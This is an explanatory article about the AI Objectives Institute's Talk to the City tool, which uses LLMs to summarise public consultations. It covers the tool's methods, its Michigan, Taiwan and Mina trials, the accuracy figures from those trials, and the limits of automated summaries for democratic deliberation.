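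Two meeting transcripts from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs mention a "Bruno" who worked with Turan. Their contents suggest that both date from autumn 2023. Neither gives his surname, but he was almost certainly Marnette. In one, *Conversation with Vehbi Deger Turan, Isabel Hou, Jia-Wei Cui*, Cui describes a meeting with Turan, Bruno and vTaiwan members about using the tool in future consultations. Cui thought Bruno was in London, where Marnette's earlier companies were.

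Turan also told the ministry about "Bruno's project" on reducing polarisation. The project, which seems to have been separate from the report generator, looked at whether a discussion was taking the right steps to stay healthy. Turan thought it was probably better for AI to guide people towards common ground than to try to write it for them. In the other transcript, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, a speaker says that Bruno was "quite interested" in incentives. The transcript attributes the remark to Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, but it sounds more like Turan. AOI's GitHub account, AIObjectives, includes a project called "incentive-modelling", but the project list does not show who wrote it.

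Marnette is not among the seven team members listed on the process card, which AOI updated in May 2024 and which gives Colleen McKenzie as the contact. A month later, Turan and McKenzie (2024) described the tool's main trials in *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?* It is unclear from either document whether Marnette had left, changed roles or not worked on that version. No known signed post, talk or code contribution shows which parts of the tool he designed.

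### The case for asking more people

The product page is unsigned, so its argument is AOI's rather than Marnette's. Turan and McKenzie later reused several sentences from the page almost word for word.

AOI worried about a spiral in which slow institutions lose the public's trust, fewer people take part, and the institutions become even less able to act. It hoped that LLMs could help governments escape this by consulting far more people, faster and in more detail. Opinion polls reach many people but are limited to narrow questions, while focus groups collect detailed views from only a few people because somebody has to read everything they say. An LLM can do that reading. According to the process card, a report on about 100 paragraph-length answers usually cost less than $10.

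On the product page, AOI presented the tool as a proof of concept and set out four research questions:

- Are current LLMs reliable enough to be useful for this?
- Which interfaces best help people understand a large collection of opinions?
- How can developers reduce the safety and quality problems of current LLMs?
- How can the project work with other researchers and be useful to them?

The trials provide the most evidence on the first question.

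### From three replies to a report

Suppose a town asks residents how to improve its buses, and three people reply. An LLM might extract five claims from their replies. The first version of the method needs a pair of numbers for each claim, so the last column gives invented ones.

| Resident | Reply | Claim | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | "The last bus leaves at nine, so I can't take evening work. And the fare has gone up twice." | Buses should run later | (0.9, 0.1) |
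| | | Fares are too high | (0.2, 0.9) |
| Tom | "I finish at the hospital at eleven and there's no bus home." | Late workers need a bus | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Lin | "It's cheaper for my family to drive. Let children travel free." | Fares are too high for families | (0.1, 0.8) |
| | | Children should travel free | (0.1, 0.9) |

The clustering version turns each claim into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for statements with similar meanings. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more. In the example, the claims about late buses are about 0.14 apart, while Rosa's two claims are about 1.06 apart. The software therefore groups Rosa's first claim with Tom's, and her second with Lin's two.

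According to Nishio's notes on the tool, *Talk to the City*, this version used a method called BERTopic. It combines UMAP, which compresses the long lists into shorter ones, with HDBSCAN, which finds areas where many points lie close together. An LLM then names each cluster. Turan told the Ministry of Digital Affairs that the LLM has to consider both what a cluster is about and what distinguishes it from the others. Otherwise it might label both clusters here "buses".

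In the later version, as Turan and McKenzie describe it, an LLM first reads all the replies and drafts a list of topics and subtopics, perhaps "Timetable" and "Cost" with a few headings under each. It then extracts the claims from each reply and files each claim under a subtopic with the words that support it. Next it merges claims that mean the same thing, so Rosa's and Lin's complaints about fares might become one claim with two quotations. Finally, the software sorts the topics by number of claims. After that merger, "Timetable" and "Cost" would tie with two claims each.

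Organisers can edit the LLM's instructions, for example to suggest themes or limit the number of topics. Turan and McKenzie found that they consistently got clear reports by generating a first list of topics and then telling the LLM which ones to merge or rename. Such edits also give the organiser some influence over the result. If the town suggests only "Timetable" and "Cost", a complaint about safety at bus stops could end up under a heading where few people would look for it.

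The product page that names Marnette as team lead describes extracting arguments first and grouping them afterwards, which matches the clustering version. The topics-first version appears in the June 2024 paper. No source gives the date of the change, so Marnette may have worked on both. Turan and McKenzie present the topics-first method as the one used in all their case studies, but the early Michigan report that Turan showed in Taiwan used clusters.

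That early software also let users chat with an LLM that represented a cluster. In the recorded talk *Scaling Deliberation @ Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*, McKenzie describes the chatbots as part of the tool. Turan was more cautious, telling the ministry that such a chatbot would probably not represent a community accurately and that the written reports were much better. Turan wanted to keep the chat feature in a separate code project so that people who distrusted it could still use the reports.

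### The Michigan test

AOI's most careful accuracy check used interviews from Michigan. Silent Cry, a nonprofit that supports formerly incarcerated people and their families, wanted to present their experiences to lawmakers. In summer 2023, twelve people recorded about eight hours of video interviews about problems in their communities and possible solutions. Ten of them had been in prison, many for more than ten years.

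The tool extracted 529 claims, and each participant checked the ones drawn from their own interview. They flagged 26, or 4.91%. Seven of these were inaccurate summaries and four were under the wrong topic, and AOI corrected all 11. It removed the other 15, which included duplicates and claims that participants wanted taken out for other reasons.

Turan and McKenzie use the term "revised error rate" for the share of claims that were removed, which was 15 claims, or 2.84% of the total. The name is misleading, because the removed claims were no longer in the report and some may have been accurate. Inaccurate summaries alone made up about 1.3% of the claims. The participants found no invented statements, a good result for 2023, when LLMs made things up more often than they do now.

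Individual results varied widely around the average. Six of the twelve participants flagged nothing, while one flagged five of 37 claims, or 13.5%. A few participants may have been harder to summarise or checked more carefully. Other reports were less accurate than this one. In the process card, the AI Objectives Institute warned that up to 10% of the opinions in its reports so far were redundant or under the wrong topic. It also noted that the LLM had used words such as "convict", which the Michigan community avoids.

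The bigger problem is that participants checked only the claims in front of them. One woman described leaving prison and being unable to find housing, although she had done everything right. She moved into an abandoned house because she felt safer there than on the street. She repaired it over the years, and the owner eventually signed it over to her. Every version of the report left her story out of the quotations supporting the claim that people need better access to housing. That claim was correct, so the omission did not count as an error.

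Turan and McKenzie concluded that LLMs were better at finding broad themes than at picking out interesting details, which was a drawback for a project meant to humanise its subjects. The videos partly made up for this, because readers could click on a claim and watch the person making it. One participant described seeing his interview in the report as an emotional experience of being recognised. Turan told the Taiwanese ministry that members of Congress had received the report, but no source shows that it changed a law or policy.

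### Taiwan and a harder test

In late 2023, the Taiwan AI Academy used the tool on a much larger collection of text. The academy had held five workshops on subjects such as medical data and education, with more than 400 participants, and had collected over 2,000 opinions from the transcripts. The report showed themes common to several workshops, such as the effects of AI on society and culture.

Turan and McKenzie saw this as evidence that an LLM can find topics the organisers did not expect. They assumed that a human analyst would mostly have followed the official workshop subjects, but they did not test this. Isabel Hou, one of the organisers, had planned to publish a report by the human facilitators alongside the tool's and ask people to comment on both. The 2024 paper does not include such a comparison. It relies on interviews in which several users said the tool explained the context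 better than earlier software, but AOI and the ministry conducted those interviews themselves.

The larger collection also produced a clear mistake. One participant asked whether smart wheelchairs would reduce how often patients came to hospital, and another asked whether technology would reduce the number of people accompanying them. One version of the report combined these into a claim neither had made, that technology might reduce how often caregivers visit the hospital. Turan and McKenzie found that such mix-ups became more likely when they asked for fewer topics, so they kept a long report that was harder to skim.

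In a third trial, the Mina Foundation, which governs a blockchain project, tested the tool on proposals about its own rules. Fewer than half the members responded, and many of those voted without giving reasons, so the tool had too little text to work with and the report was sparse. Turan and McKenzie still thought the tool suited such groups, because an LLM has no stake in the outcome, whereas a member who summarises the others' views gains influence over them. But whoever edits the LLM's instructions gains some of the same influence.

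### What a summary cannot do

Even a perfectly accurate summary would not replace democratic deliberation, in which people hear each other's reasons and sometimes change their minds. People who contribute to a Talk to the City report may never meet. AOI acknowledged in the process card that automated analysis cannot replace human discussion and that the tool lacked the back-and-forth through which groups find common ground. In a transcript on SayIt, an online archive of meetings, an AOI speaker likewise said the institute had not yet built a way to feed reports back into a continuing conversation.

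Officials in Taiwan raised a related problem. Wendy Hsueh told the Ministry of Digital Affairs meeting that a public discussion is invalid unless its results feed back into government policy. Turan gave the example of the US consultation on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. The consultation drew more than 20 million submissions, and officials were supposed to read and consider them all. An LLM can make that many submissions readable, but it cannot force a government to act on them or to explain why it hasn't.

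AOI addressed doubts about accuracy mainly by linking every claim to the quotations it was based on. A reader who checks the quotations can see that the two hospital questions do not support the claim about caregivers. Turan and McKenzie also recommended asking participants to confirm their own summaries, as in Michigan, and comparing the LLM's account with a quick human one.

This is a good answer to the worry that an LLM will misquote people, but it does much less about omissions. Turan and McKenzie themselves saw a risk that training LLMs to avoid offensive language would lead them to soften or distort unpopular opinions. If an LLM dropped such an opinion completely, readers would have no quotation to check and would have to search the original text to find it.

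In the discussion with Turan, Tang questioned whether a summary should always stay close to the speaker's words. Tang argued that a paraphrase the speaker can "barely live with" may be what helps an opponent understand the idea, and that helping groups understand each other necessarily involves some misrepresentation. Human mediators also misrepresent people, but the speaker is usually in the room and can object. Tang suggested presenting the summaries at live meetings where people could correct them. That would restore some of the discussion that the software leaves out, but it would make the process slower.

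### Use in 2025 and 2026

By September 2025, the project's technical introduction, *Talk to the City*, described an online service that arranges claims into topics and subtopics, the structure of the later version. On social media, AI Objectives Institute (2025) advertised for a senior engineer to support a growing number of partnerships. It also announced that it would present the tool at a public technology event in New York on 4 November 2025, the city's election day.

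In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, named Talk to the City alongside vTaiwan and Polis, a survey tool that groups people by how they vote on each other's statements. It described LLM-based tools of this kind as a partial but meaningful solution to the old problem that discussions tend to become shallower as more people join.
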